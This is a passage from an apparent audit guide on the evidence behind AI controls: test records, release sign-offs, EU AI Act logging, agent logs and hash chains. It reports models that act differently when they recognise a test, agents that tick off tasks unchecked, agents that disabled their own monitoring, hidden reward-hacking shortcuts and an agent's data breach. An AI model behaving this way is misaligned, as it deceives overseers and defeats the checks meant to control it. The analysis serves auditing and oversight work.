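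Spot checks were a poor substitute for complete lists. Rerunning a random 10% of reused steps and adding any missing inputs this revealed to the lists reduced the number of affected changes by at most 22%, because new gaps kept appearing. Automatically generating the whole list once the first missing input was found cut the number by up to 55%, and automatically generating lists from the start cut it by 87%. Rerunning everything after any change to an unlisted file worked about as well as automatic lists but avoided only 45.3% of the work.

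Many of the projects are student or personal work, and most changes never become releases, so these percentages may not hold for a company's test reports. The more general finding is that even a perfect gate depends on a list that people often get wrong. An auditor can test the list at any company by comparing it with the files the test actually opens.

The study also shows how hard it can be to repeat a test from its records. The researchers tried to rerun 40 of the flagged steps, running the version before the change twice and the version after it once. Only three steps finished with matching results from the two runs of the earlier version, and the change had altered the output of one of those three. Many of the others lacked a file or software package, or stopped with an error. Four gave different results in two runs of the same version, so even an auditor with every file could not have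 reproduced the original result exactly.

A test result can also expire when the system hasn't changed. Gomez and colleagues note that assurance from tests of a model itself decays quickly because people find new prompts that get past its safeguards. Assurance about logging and access controls lasts longer, they say, because those systems change more slowly. Test results for a credit model warrant an expiry date because applicants and the economy change. A fairness result from before a wave of redundancies may be a poor guide to the applications that follow.

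### Models that recognise a test

A test is useful only if the system behaves similarly in real use. The lender's credit model applies the same calculation to every application, so an audit doesn't change its results. A language model might behave better during an audit, because it can sometimes detect from a prompt that it is being tested.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a simple classifier can be trained to separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of six models. On the measure the lender uses for its accuracy threshold, where guessing scores 0.5, the classifier scored above 0.7 for every model. This shows that internal activity differs between the two kinds of prompt, but not that the models behave differently as a result.

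Evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes how models behave. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several experiments. In one, increasing or reducing models' awareness of a test changed their behaviour on safety questions, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In another, adding or removing a model's written remarks about being tested had at most small effects on its answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on standard tests can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

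Recognising a test can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects a simulation in which its actions have no consequences. How much this affects a report's weight depends on what the test was for. The two Astra models broke into the institute's network, which proves they were able to, whether or not they recognised the simulation. Good conduct is weaker evidence, because the model may have behaved well only for the test. A failure to do something dangerous is also weaker evidence if the model might have held back.

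An outside evaluator once declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions this case, citing an Anthropic document. The evaluator's records could still prove that testing took place, even though the evaluator would not draw a conclusion about the model from it.

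A good report on a language model's conduct should include what the testers did about the possibility that the model recognised the test and behaved differently. They can use prompts taken from real conversations, which are harder to tell apart from ordinary use. With access to the model's internals, they may be able to suppress its awareness of the test. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. A customer who uses a model over the internet normally can't adjust its internal activity. Searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about a test is easier, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. If a report includes the finding "no sign of test awareness", the auditor should ask whether the testers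 looked at anything besides what the model wrote.

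## What can a release sign-off prove?

In a release sign-off, someone with authority approves one version of a system to go live. The sign-off can prove that this person accepted the version before release and is answerable for it, but not that the decision was right. A signature alone is also poor evidence that the person thought about the decision.

The control exists because someone has to decide whether the test results justify a release. The lender's March version passed its accuracy test, but the test loans lacked self-employed borrowers, and somebody had to decide whether that was a reason to wait.

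### What the record should hold

Suppose the risk officer approved the March version with restrictions. A full record would have seven entries, and an auditor could compare each one with something outside the sign-off.

| Item | Entry for the March version | What the auditor compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Approver and authority | The risk officer, under an appointment dated 1 January | The appointment, and any limits on what the officer may approve |
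| Exact version | A hash covering the model file and its settings | The system in use |
| Evidence seen | The validation report and impact assessment, each with its own hash | The log of who opened those files, and when |
| Open objections | A validator's concern that the test loans included no self-employed borrowers | The validator's own report |
| Conditions | No loan above €5,000 to a self-employed applicant until the team has tested the model on such loans | Loans in the live log |
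| Expiry | 30 June | The date the version stopped scoring applicants |
| Time | 14 March, 10:42 | The first live score from that version |

Sign-offs often leave out the evidence, and "approved on the basis of testing" does not identify it. If the validation team reissued its report on 15 March with worse results for young borrowers, a hash of the report recorded in the sign-off would show that the officer had seen only the earlier version. This record protects the officer and helps the auditor.

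An approval that lists an objection is usually better evidence than one with an empty objections box, because it shows that the officer knew about the problem and accepted it. An empty box could mean that nobody objected or that nobody passed the objection on. The expiry date matters because an approval without one stays in force after the reasons for it no longer apply.

### Review and approval

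Reviewing a system means examining it and reporting what is wrong with it, while approving it means deciding, with authority, what happens next. At the lender, the validation team reviews each version and the risk officer approves it. An auditor needs evidence of both, because the officer could ignore an excellent review or approve a version that nobody had reviewed.

One signature often stands for both, especially when a person has to confirm what software proposes. In 2023, for example, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. PXDX compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for that diagnosis. If they didn't match, the software marked the claim for denial and a company doctor signed the denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer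 rejects it on medical grounds. PXDX used a fixed list, which is much simpler than most AI, but many organisations rely on the same control for AI decisions.

Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to sign 50 denials. Every denial had a doctor's signature, so an auditor who checked only for signatures would have found no deviations.

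Even without the timings, the number of denials limits how long each review could have taken. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February. A doctor who worked eight hours a day for 40 days and did nothing else would have had less than ten seconds for each. Cigna's dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorisation, a decision made before treatment about whether to cover it, according to a later ProPublica article that the doctors' group PNHP republished. At that pace, 121,000 claims would take about 8,000 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work. Routine blood tests should take less time to review than expensive procedures, but four minutes is 200 times as long as 1.2 seconds.

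Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. It also said the system sped up payment for routine screenings and that, because the reviews came after treatment, nobody was denied care. In a broadcast interview on OPB's site, the reporter Maya Miller agreed that the software automatically approved claims that matched the list, but said the investigation was about the claims it marked for denial. Faster payment of other claims doesn't show that doctors reviewed the ones marked for denial.

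Timestamps can mislead, because a doctor might study a file for ten minutes and then take one second to sign. An auditor could rule this out by checking whether the doctors had opened the patients' files. In Cigna's case, former employees said the doctors did not see patient records. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, also said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

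Muney argued that the list only identified claims Cigna already had a right to deny. If so, the important decision was what to put on the list, and that decision left records too. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage. In a presentation, the company estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and warned of "a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. That decision resembles a release sign-off much more than the doctors' signatures do. An auditor would want to know who approved it and whether a suitable specialist had decided which conditions justified the test.

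A low number of complaints would not have shown that the denials were correct, because Cigna itself expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an independent doctor read the medical record and found the test necessary. The independent doctor had in effect reperformed the control, though one case is weak evidence about the other 300,000 denials.

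### How an auditor tests a sign-off

The simplest test is to compare the time spent with the amount there was to read. If the lender's validation report has 12,000 words, it takes about 50 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. An officer who first opened it at 10:31 and approved the version at 10:42 can't have read it all on screen. There may be a good explanation, such as a printed copy or a two-hour meeting with the validators the day before, and the auditor should ask for evidence of it. A long interval proves less than a short one, because a file can stay open when no one is reading it.

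Four approvals in a year are too few to show whether the officer would ever refuse, but the auditor can check earlier years. If one version in ten deserves refusal, an officer who refuses every such version has a 12% chance of approving 20 in a row (0.9²⁰). Five years without a refusal would therefore be a reason to look more closely, as long as the same officer held the post throughout and weak versions weren't being withdrawn before sign-off.

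Conditions are easier to test, and they show whether an approval had any effect. For the March version, the auditor can search the live log for loans above €5,000 to self-employed applicants. If 40 were made before the team ran its extra test, the officer set a sensible limit but the lender did not follow it. The auditor should also check who was responsible for each condition, because a limit recorded only in the officer's notes may never have reached the staff who set up the software.

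The auditor tests the approver's independence by checking who they report to, who sets their pay, and whether they worked on the version being released. If a risk officer's bonus depends on the number of loans made, the officer loses money by refusing a release. The change log may show that the approver wrote some of the code. Some closeness is hard to avoid in a small company, where the only person who understands the model may have helped build it. A second approver from outside the team would help in that case.

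If the lender's rules let a director overrule the risk officer, the director should make a separate record of the officer's objection and the reason for going ahead. If directors have overruled two of the officer's three refusals, the officer is acting more as an adviser than an approver.

The auditor should also count emergency releases. One in five years is unremarkable, but if two of this year's four releases were emergencies, staff may be using the emergency procedure to avoid the ordinary one. The release dates can help show why staff used it. A new version that had to go live the day before a sales deadline is less plausible as an emergency than a security fix on a Saturday night. For an ordinary release, a late approval is a deviation even if the officer would have approved it in time.

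### Effective challenge in bank guidance

American bank regulators use the term "effective challenge" for criticism of a model by people who are expert, objective and able to get something changed. The term became familiar through SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve wrote there that effective challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence".

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and lists similar qualities for the people who perform it: expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to bring about changes.

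Standing is the quality a signature is least likely to reveal, because a validator can write a perceptive objection that nobody acts on. An auditor can test for standing by listing the year's objections and finding out what happened to each. Suppose the lender's validators raised 12. The developers changed the model in response to five, and the risk officer set conditions because of four and rejected two with reasons. The remaining objection has no answer, so the auditor should start there.

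In its guidance, the Federal Reserve says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on the bank's organisational structure. A validator who works in the same department as the developers is therefore not automatically a problem, although the guidance mentions conflicts of interest between reporting lines. A bank can also use a model before validation is complete if the need is urgent. In that case, it should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. An auditor would expect the sign-off to list those controls as conditions.

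An auditor can't treat a departure from SR 26-2 as a breach. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it says non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. Davis Polk calls this a deliberate change, because examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law. Regulators can still act if poor model risk management leads to illegal or unsafe practices, and an auditor can still test whether a bank followed its own policy.

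SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions. One of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), has since issued a framework for its examiners that mainly concerns these systems. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) takes its title from a recent executive order's term for AI. Independent challenge is one of the framework's 16 components. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework also describes human-in-the-loop control as review and approval before anyone uses an output or the system acts. A signature without a review would not meet that description. The framework suggests that banks could require approval at important points in a system's life, but it creates no requirements.

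In a footnote to its framework, OCC (2026) discloses that it prepared the document with the help of AI, and that the content was "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human". This sign-off omits the person's name, their authority and the date. That may be enough for a public notice, and the agency may keep a fuller record, but a sentence like this would be of very little use to a bank's auditor.

### Automated release gates

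The lender's release block is a gate that checks only for the risk officer's approval. The gate that Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built also checks the test results for the release, and when it holds a version back, it lists a reason for each unmet requirement.

An automated gate compares the model identifiers every time, so it can catch a fairness report that describes last quarter's model, which a busy officer may miss. For nine compulsory tests, the comparison nearly always took less than half a millisecond. The gate also records every version it held back. Such refusals are scarce in human sign-offs, and an auditor can use them to check whether staff fixed the problem, supplied the missing evidence, or switched the gate off.

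*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a more ambitious gate that would issue a signed certificate, in effect licensing a system for a particular purpose in a particular jurisdiction. If any required kind of evidence were missing, the gate would refuse the certificate or refer the case to a person. Each certificate would record the permitted use, the policy version, any conditions, a hash of the evidence and an expiry date. It would also show whether anyone had revoked it, so that a hospital or insurer could find out that an approval had ended after an incident. The certificate has no entry for open objections, which an officer would probably want to see.

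The proposal also contains an example of a mistake that a gate can't catch. The system receives five scores, and the gate approves it if all five reach the threshold. But one score is for risk, which Saparning defines as the probability and severity of harm, and another is for the size of the effects on third parties. Taken literally, the rule would make it easier for a more harmful system to pass. Saparning presumably intends higher scores to mean safer systems. A person reading the rule might spot the problem, but a gate would apply it as written to every release.

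Gates also depend on honest inputs. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla assume that authorised testers report what they measured and that nobody has tampered with the gate or the policy. A false result with a valid signature would pass. So would a result made out of date by a change to an input nobody listed. In their replay of public projects, this happened with all 1,237 such changes.

Even with perfect inputs, a gate can't determine whether 0.75 is a high enough score or whether it matters that the test loans included no self-employed borrowers. A risk officer is there to answer those questions. The two controls work best together if the gate checks that the evidence is complete and current, and the officer spends the time saved interpreting it. An officer who sees "all checks passed" may stop reading, so an auditor should apply the same tests to the officer's approvals after the lender introduces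 a gate.

### Release decisions at AI developers

Developers of the most capable AI models have safety frameworks that set out how they assess a model's dangers and who decides how to respond. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside summary of version 3.0, the company evaluates the model and gathers internal feedback before its Responsible Scaling Officer makes a determination. This role resembles that of the lender's risk officer. According to the summary, the new version also puts less emphasis on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, which leaves more to the judgement of the people who sign.

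Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) announced two products that share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and organisations have to apply for it. A hash of the model file couldn't distinguish the two, so a sign-off for either should also identify its safeguards.

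Before the release, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-2 concerns whether a model could replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a novel weapon. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's safety report, quotes results from exercises in which people used the model on two difficult research scenarios.

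Some of the results suggested a large benefit from the model. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it, as did 14 of 16 in the other. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. The teams also had trouble with the surrounding software and tools, so the exercise may have understated what the model could do in a better set-up.

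Mowshowitz agrees that the model was below the threshold, but asks what result would have put it above. At the lender, anyone can compare 0.78 with 0.75 and reach the same answer. Without a similar cutoff for CB-2, an auditor could confirm who made the judgement, when, and on what evidence, but could not repeat it and expect the same answer. It would be hard to reduce the danger of a novel weapon to one number, but a company could write down before testing which results would change its judgement, such as several teams producing plans that experts rated as feasible.

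Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Each new model looks a little more capable than the last, and the company decides whether the difference matters. An auditor can partly guard against this by comparing a series of sign-offs. The rise from 8.4 to 15 working days is nearly 80%, and a few more increases of that size would be hard to call incremental.

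In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much, and instead gave it to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. This shows that the company doesn't always choose a full release. It is weaker evidence that its policy's thresholds are effective, because the policy did not require the restriction, according to the outside summary.

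The same model led to a dispute about when a release happens. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk discussion when it releases a significantly more capable model. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company was late, because its launch partners had access weeks before the public announcement on 7 April. Anthropic treated the model as publicly deployed by the announcement date, and the post acknowledges that the company has not defined public release. The lender could have the same dispute about a trial in one branch. If its policy requires approval "before release", the policy should specify whether release begins with the first trial applicant.

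## What can monitoring logs prove?

Monitoring begins once an AI system is in use, and most monitoring records are logs, which software writes as events happen. A log is often the best evidence of what a system did and when, because nobody has to remember to write it. But monitoring is a control only if somebody responds to the problems it finds, and even a complete log of the lender's credit scores would not show whether anyone noticed a bad one.

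### From the event to closure

Suppose the lender's software sends an alert whenever the model refuses more than 60% of applications in a two-hour period. An analyst must open the alert within an hour, deal with the cause and close the alert. One Tuesday at 10:00, a data supplier starts sending applicants' monthly incomes instead of their annual ones, so every applicant appears to earn a twelfth of their real income.

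| Link | Record | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Event | None at the lender | Nothing yet |
| Log entry | Scores for 40 applications between 10:00 and 12:00, including 30 refusals | The model refused 75% of applicants |
| Alert | Message to the analyst on duty at 12:01 | The software detected the refusals |
| Human review | The analyst's note at 12:20 about the monthly incomes | Somebody investigated and found a likely cause |
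| Action | The analyst's command to pause the model at 12:35 | The analyst tried to stop the error |
| Closure | The team leader's entry at 16:10, after the supplier's correction and new scores for the 30 applicants | The team leader considered the problem solved |

Each record proves only that its own step took place. If the records ended with the alert, they would be evidence against the control, because the software would have found a problem and there would be no record that anyone followed the procedure for dealing with it. The analyst might have handled the alert without recording it, but then the live log should show some effect, such as a pause in scoring. If it doesn't, the auditor should record a deviation.

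Sometimes the software fails to send an alert. To check for this, the auditor can apply the 60% rule to the whole year's scores and compare the results with the alerts sent. If the rule should have produced 14 alerts and the software sent 11, the control failed three times before any analyst was involved.

Closing an alert is the easiest step to rush. If the software lets staff close alerts in bulk, an analyst could clear 80 in a minute, and those closures would be no better evidence of review than the 1.2-second denials at Cigna. Even a careful closing note is only a claim that the problem is over, which the auditor can test by checking whether refusals returned to normal after 16:10.

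*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes companies that offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would include a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The lender's duty rota could name the reviewer, but only the alert's history shows what that person did.

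### Logging duties in the AI Act

Four articles of the EU's AI Act deal with logs and monitoring. They will apply to systems like the lender's from 2 December 2027.

Under the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must allow automatic logging throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so the lender has to choose its own. Logs for remote biometric identification must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

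According to the text on RGPD's *Article 19* page, providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Deployers have the same minimum, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Six months is short for an audit. If an auditor arrives in January to examine the previous calendar year, a lender that keeps logs for only six months will have almost nothing from before July.

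Deployers must also monitor the system according to its instructions for use. Providers have a broader duty under Article 72, which requires a documented system for monitoring a product after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, so waiting for complaints would not be enough. One purpose is to let providers correct problems in time, according to the Commission's *Recital 155* page.

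Monitoring under Article 72 must follow a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template, only three months before the duties begin. The plan is a policy, so an auditor also needs the data the provider collected and evidence that somebody analysed it.

If the lender is a financial institution whose internal governance EU financial-services law already regulates, it meets the deployer's monitoring duty by following that law's governance rules. It can also build the provider's monitoring into its existing plans if they offer equivalent protection. Article 19, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, requires providers that are such institutions to keep their logs with their other financial-services documentation, and Article 26 has a matching rule for deployers. An auditor may therefore find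 the evidence in the lender's general risk files instead of a folder about AI.

This year's amendments let the AI Office order companies it supervises to retain any data and documents needed to assess compliance, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Such an order can preserve only logs that still exist, and it would probably not cover the lender, which its national financial supervisor normally oversees.

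A retention policy doesn't prove that the logs are available. IAPP observes that most mid-sized companies have such policies but often can't prove that the policies cover particular AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. An auditor can test both by picking an application from five months ago and asking staff to produce all its log entries.

### The unfinished logging standards

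ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard that will describe common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems. Voting on the draft closed on 11 February 2026, according to the Serbian standards body's page, ISS's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard had reached its final draft by June, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it at that stage. DIN, the German standards body, already uses the name "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, but the year in that name doesn't prove that the standard has been published.

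iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* gives 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European version. A separate European standard, prEN 18229-1, covers logging under the AI Act itself. On 28 May 2026 it entered the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment on the draft. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists the standard as planned for publication on 30 May 2027 and not harmonised, so following it does not yet give a company a presumption of compliance.

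If both standards appear on time, companies will have about six months to adapt before the logging duties begin. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) acknowledges that late standards have already made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Both standards connect logging with risk management. According to VDE, a German electrical engineering association, the draft of EN 18229-1 requires organisations to use risk management to identify which events to log. The draft distinguishes changes inside the system, such as its data or performance, from changes outside it, such as its users. A company can already follow this approach by starting from the harms in its impact assessment. The lender's assessment identified wrongful refusals of self-employed people, so its log should include each applicant's employment status, which is needed to calculate the refusal rate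 for that group.

### What to log for a scoring model and an agent

For a scoring model, one entry per application is usually enough if it contains the application number, time, version identifier, inputs, score, cut-off and any flag. The human review and the lender's answer need their own timestamped entries with the same application number.

The cut-off is easy to forget. If the lender raised it in May, applicants with the same score could get different answers in April and June, and the scores alone wouldn't explain why. The inputs are just as important. When the supplier sent the wrong incomes on Tuesday, a log of scores would have shown that refusals rose, but the analyst needed the incomes to find the cause.

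An AI agent needs a more detailed log because it chooses its own steps. Suppose the lender uses an agent to collect missing documents. It can read application files, email applicants and update their recorded income. An entry such as "application 4471 completed" would reveal very little about what it did. A useful log would include:

- who requested the task, and any other agents that passed it on;
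- the versions of the agent's model, instructions and tools;
- every use of a tool, including the file or person it affected;
- whether each action succeeded;
- any permission check or human approval, and its result;
- an identifier that connects all the steps of one task.

Two of these items address problems described in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026). When one agent passes a task to another, existing permission software typically checks only the most recent caller. A log based on that software might identify the agent that sent an email but not the employee who asked for it.

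Tallam also warns that several permitted actions can together produce a result nobody authorised. The lender's agent may be allowed to read bank statements and to email people outside the company, but doing one after the other could leak an applicant's financial details. Without a task identifier, the two log entries would look unrelated and harmless.

### Gaps in 45 real agent sessions

A log of the actions an agent requested can include some that never succeeded. *Soei*, the proposal for recording the work of agents that write software, includes a study of 45 sessions between April and October 2026. All came from one of its two authors, an Intel developer who used an agent called VS Code Copilot for ordinary work. The agent made 3,548 requests to edit files, and 40 of them never succeeded. A log that recorded edits when the agent requested them would have shown all 3,548 as done.

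A larger gap was in work that the agent marked as complete. In 322 cases, the agent edited files for an item on its to-do list and then ticked the item off. In 186 of those cases (57.8%), it ran no check between the edit and the tick. An auditor should therefore treat "completed" in an agent's log as a claim and look for a later entry that supports it.

The study also looked at 893 episodes in which the agent edited code, each running from one human instruction to the next. A set of rules classified 25.1% as ending without any check after the last edit. The developer then reviewed 30 episodes with each label, without seeing the labels, and found that the rules had correctly labeled 25 of the "unchecked" episodes and 29 of the "checked" ones. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimate to 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.1% to 35.7%.

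Connections between sessions were also hard to see. In 24 pairs of sessions, one session read a file that the other had written. A simple rule that linked two sessions if one started within ten minutes of the other ending found only six of these pairs, because the median gap between writing and reading was 8.8 days. Some sessions were so long that a tool that reloaded only 2 MiB of each session's log (about two million characters of plain text) would have lost 48.1% of the data.

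These figures come from one developer and one product, so the rates could be very different elsewhere. They may overstate the gaps, because the developer may have tested some of the work by hand, outside the agent, which the log could not record. They may also understate the gaps, because the rules counted any check that ran, even if it failed. The study is good evidence that each gap occurs in ordinary work, but weak evidence of how common it is.

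### Keeping context without keeping secrets

A log with more context helps investigators but can do more damage if it leaks. The same *Soei* study found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records, across 16 of the 45 sessions. Only 44 of these were prompts from the developer. The agent had repeated such strings in 654 of its own messages and 628 instructions to tools. Some matches may be false alarms, but 208 had the distinctive format of a real access key.

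*Soei* removes most of this material before storing anything. Its log keeps the type of each event, the time and whether the action succeeded, but leaves out messages, commands, file contents and the agent's reasoning. A search of the log found no passwords or keys. This limits auditors, who could see that the agent had edited a file but not what it had changed.

That loss would be a bigger problem at the lender, where an auditor needs the applicant's documents to reperform a human review. Without them, the log would show only that the review happened. As a compromise, the lender could store the documents separately, with tighter access and their own deletion date, and put only their hashes in the log. While a document exists, an auditor can use its hash to check that nobody has altered it. After the lender deletes it, the log still shows that the reviewer had a document, but nobody can find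 out what it contained.

If the lender hashed only a monthly income, someone could work out the income by hashing every amount from €0 to €20,000 and checking which hash matched. Appending a long random number to the income before hashing prevents this, provided the lender keeps the number secret.

### How a tamper-evident log works

None of the four AI Act articles on logs and monitoring requires tamper-evident logs, but such logs can make edited records much easier to detect. The usual method is a hash chain, in which the software computes each entry's hash from the text of the entry and the hash of the one before it. *Soei* uses this formula:

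hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, ‖ means joining the two, and H is the standard hash function SHA-256. The table shows a chain of three entries, with invented four-character hashes in place of the real 64-character ones.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02, model flags application 4471 and recommends refusal | 0000 | 7c1e |
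| 2 | 09:40, reviewer decides that refusal would be wrong | 7c1e | b25a |
| 3 | 10:05, lender refuses the application | b25a | e903 |

The lender refused an applicant whom its reviewer wanted to approve. Suppose a manager tries to hide this by changing entry 2 to "reviewer agrees with refusal".

1. The auditor recomputes the hash of entry 2 and gets 41d8 instead of the stored b25a, which reveals the change.
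2. If the manager has also replaced the stored hash with 41d8, entry 3 still gives b25a as the previous hash, so the two entries don't match.
3. If the manager corrects that as well, the hash of entry 3 changes from e903 to 5f60. The manager has to replace this hash too, and then repeat the process for every later entry.

After the last replacement, the chain is consistent again, and nothing inside it reveals the change. Someone with the right access could rebuild the *Soei* log in about 0.45 seconds, the time the software took to write all 42,398 events on a laptop. In *Soei*'s own test, the software detected a change to a single entry in the middle of the log, as in the first step above, but the test did not cover a full rebuild.

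Detecting a rebuilt chain requires an outside anchor, a copy of a recent hash that the lender can't alter. For example, the lender could send its latest hash to its audit firm at 18:00 every day. If the firm received e903 but entry 3 now has the hash 5f60, somebody has rewritten the log. The anchor would also reveal that someone had deleted entry 3, even though the two remaining entries would form a valid chain. But it protects only entries logged before 18:00, and only from changes made after the hash is sent. If a manager changed entry 2 and rebuilt the chain at noon, the lender would send the firm a hash of the false version.

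Even a perfectly anchored chain can't reveal an event that never entered the log. If the review software had been disconnected that morning, the chain would go straight from the flag to the refusal and pass every check. The chain would also preserve a false entry in the same way as a true one. To find missing events, the auditor has to compare the log with records kept elsewhere, such as the refusal emails on the mail server. Staeves and colleagues note that data about users may survive with third parties after a company has deleted its own copy, and that public reviews can reveal how a system's behaviour changed over time.

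### Separating audit records from ordinary logs

Engineers keep ordinary logs mainly to find faults, and they may change the format or delete old entries whenever that suits their work. An auditor needs records that people outside the team can still understand a year later. Several 2026 proposals therefore include a separate audit record, but its contents differ from one proposal to another.

| Proposal | What the audit record contains | How the software gets it | Evidence that it works |
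|---|---|---|---|
| *Soei* | Agents' actions, whether they succeeded, and later checks | It reads the logs of existing agents | A prototype, with 45 real sessions |
| Tallam | Each decision to allow, change or stop an agent's action, with who delegated the task | It makes the decisions itself | Tests of the core software, but not of the full system with live agents |
| Ojewale and colleagues | Approvals and waivers alongside technical events | Other software and people send it events | Open-source software |

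*Soei* would be easier to introduce because it works with a company's existing agents. But it depends on the log that the agent's maker chose to provide, and the maker can change the format without notice.

Tallam's system stands between the agent and its tools. It can pause an action, narrow the agent's permissions or refer a decision to a person, and it records every decision in an audit log. Every action that goes through the system is therefore recorded, but an agent with another route to a tool could act without leaving a record. In tests of the core software, the researcher could reconstruct the evidence in every trial. The broader safety properties are supported by arguments, not formal proofs.

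For the lender's document agent, Tallam's approach would give stronger evidence about emails to people outside the company, because none could go out until the system had made and recorded a decision. *Soei*'s approach may be enough for low-risk work that somebody checks afterwards.

With either approach, the agent should not control its own records. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed that its agents weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

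### Written reasoning as a log

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or use a tool. A company can log this text and search it for signs of misconduct. The text is the model's own account and may leave things out, even though it can look like a record of why the model acted.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that showed how misleading a model's written reasoning can become. Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to get a good result without doing the task as intended, but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, so someone who monitored only the reasoning might have concluded that the model had largely stopped taking them. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2%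 to 36.4%.

Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The result also suggests that auditors should give more weight to an incriminating remark than to the absence of one. If a model writes that it will delete a failing test to make its code pass, that is good evidence of a problem, and the auditor can check whether it deleted the test. Without such a remark, the model may still have taken a shortcut, since even the lower figure of 11.2% is far from zero.

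An auditor should ask the developer whether training ever rewarded or penalised the reasoning text, because the text alone won't reveal this. The auditor should also compare the reasoning with the log of the model's actions. *Soei* sensibly ranks observed events above the agent's reports on questions about what happened. For example, if the reasoning includes "I ran the tests" but the tool log shows no test run, the auditor should conclude that the tests probably did not run.

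Google could count the unmentioned shortcuts only because it could detect them without relying on the model's remarks. A company that wants to use reasoning text as a control needs a similar check. It could give the model tasks where a shortcut leaves an obvious trace, such as a deleted file, then measure how often the model mentions the shortcut in its reasoning.

### Incident records

An incident record collects the evidence about one failure, from the first sign of trouble to the final correction. It often includes facts that no automatic log contains, such as who was harmed and when the company told them.

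In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

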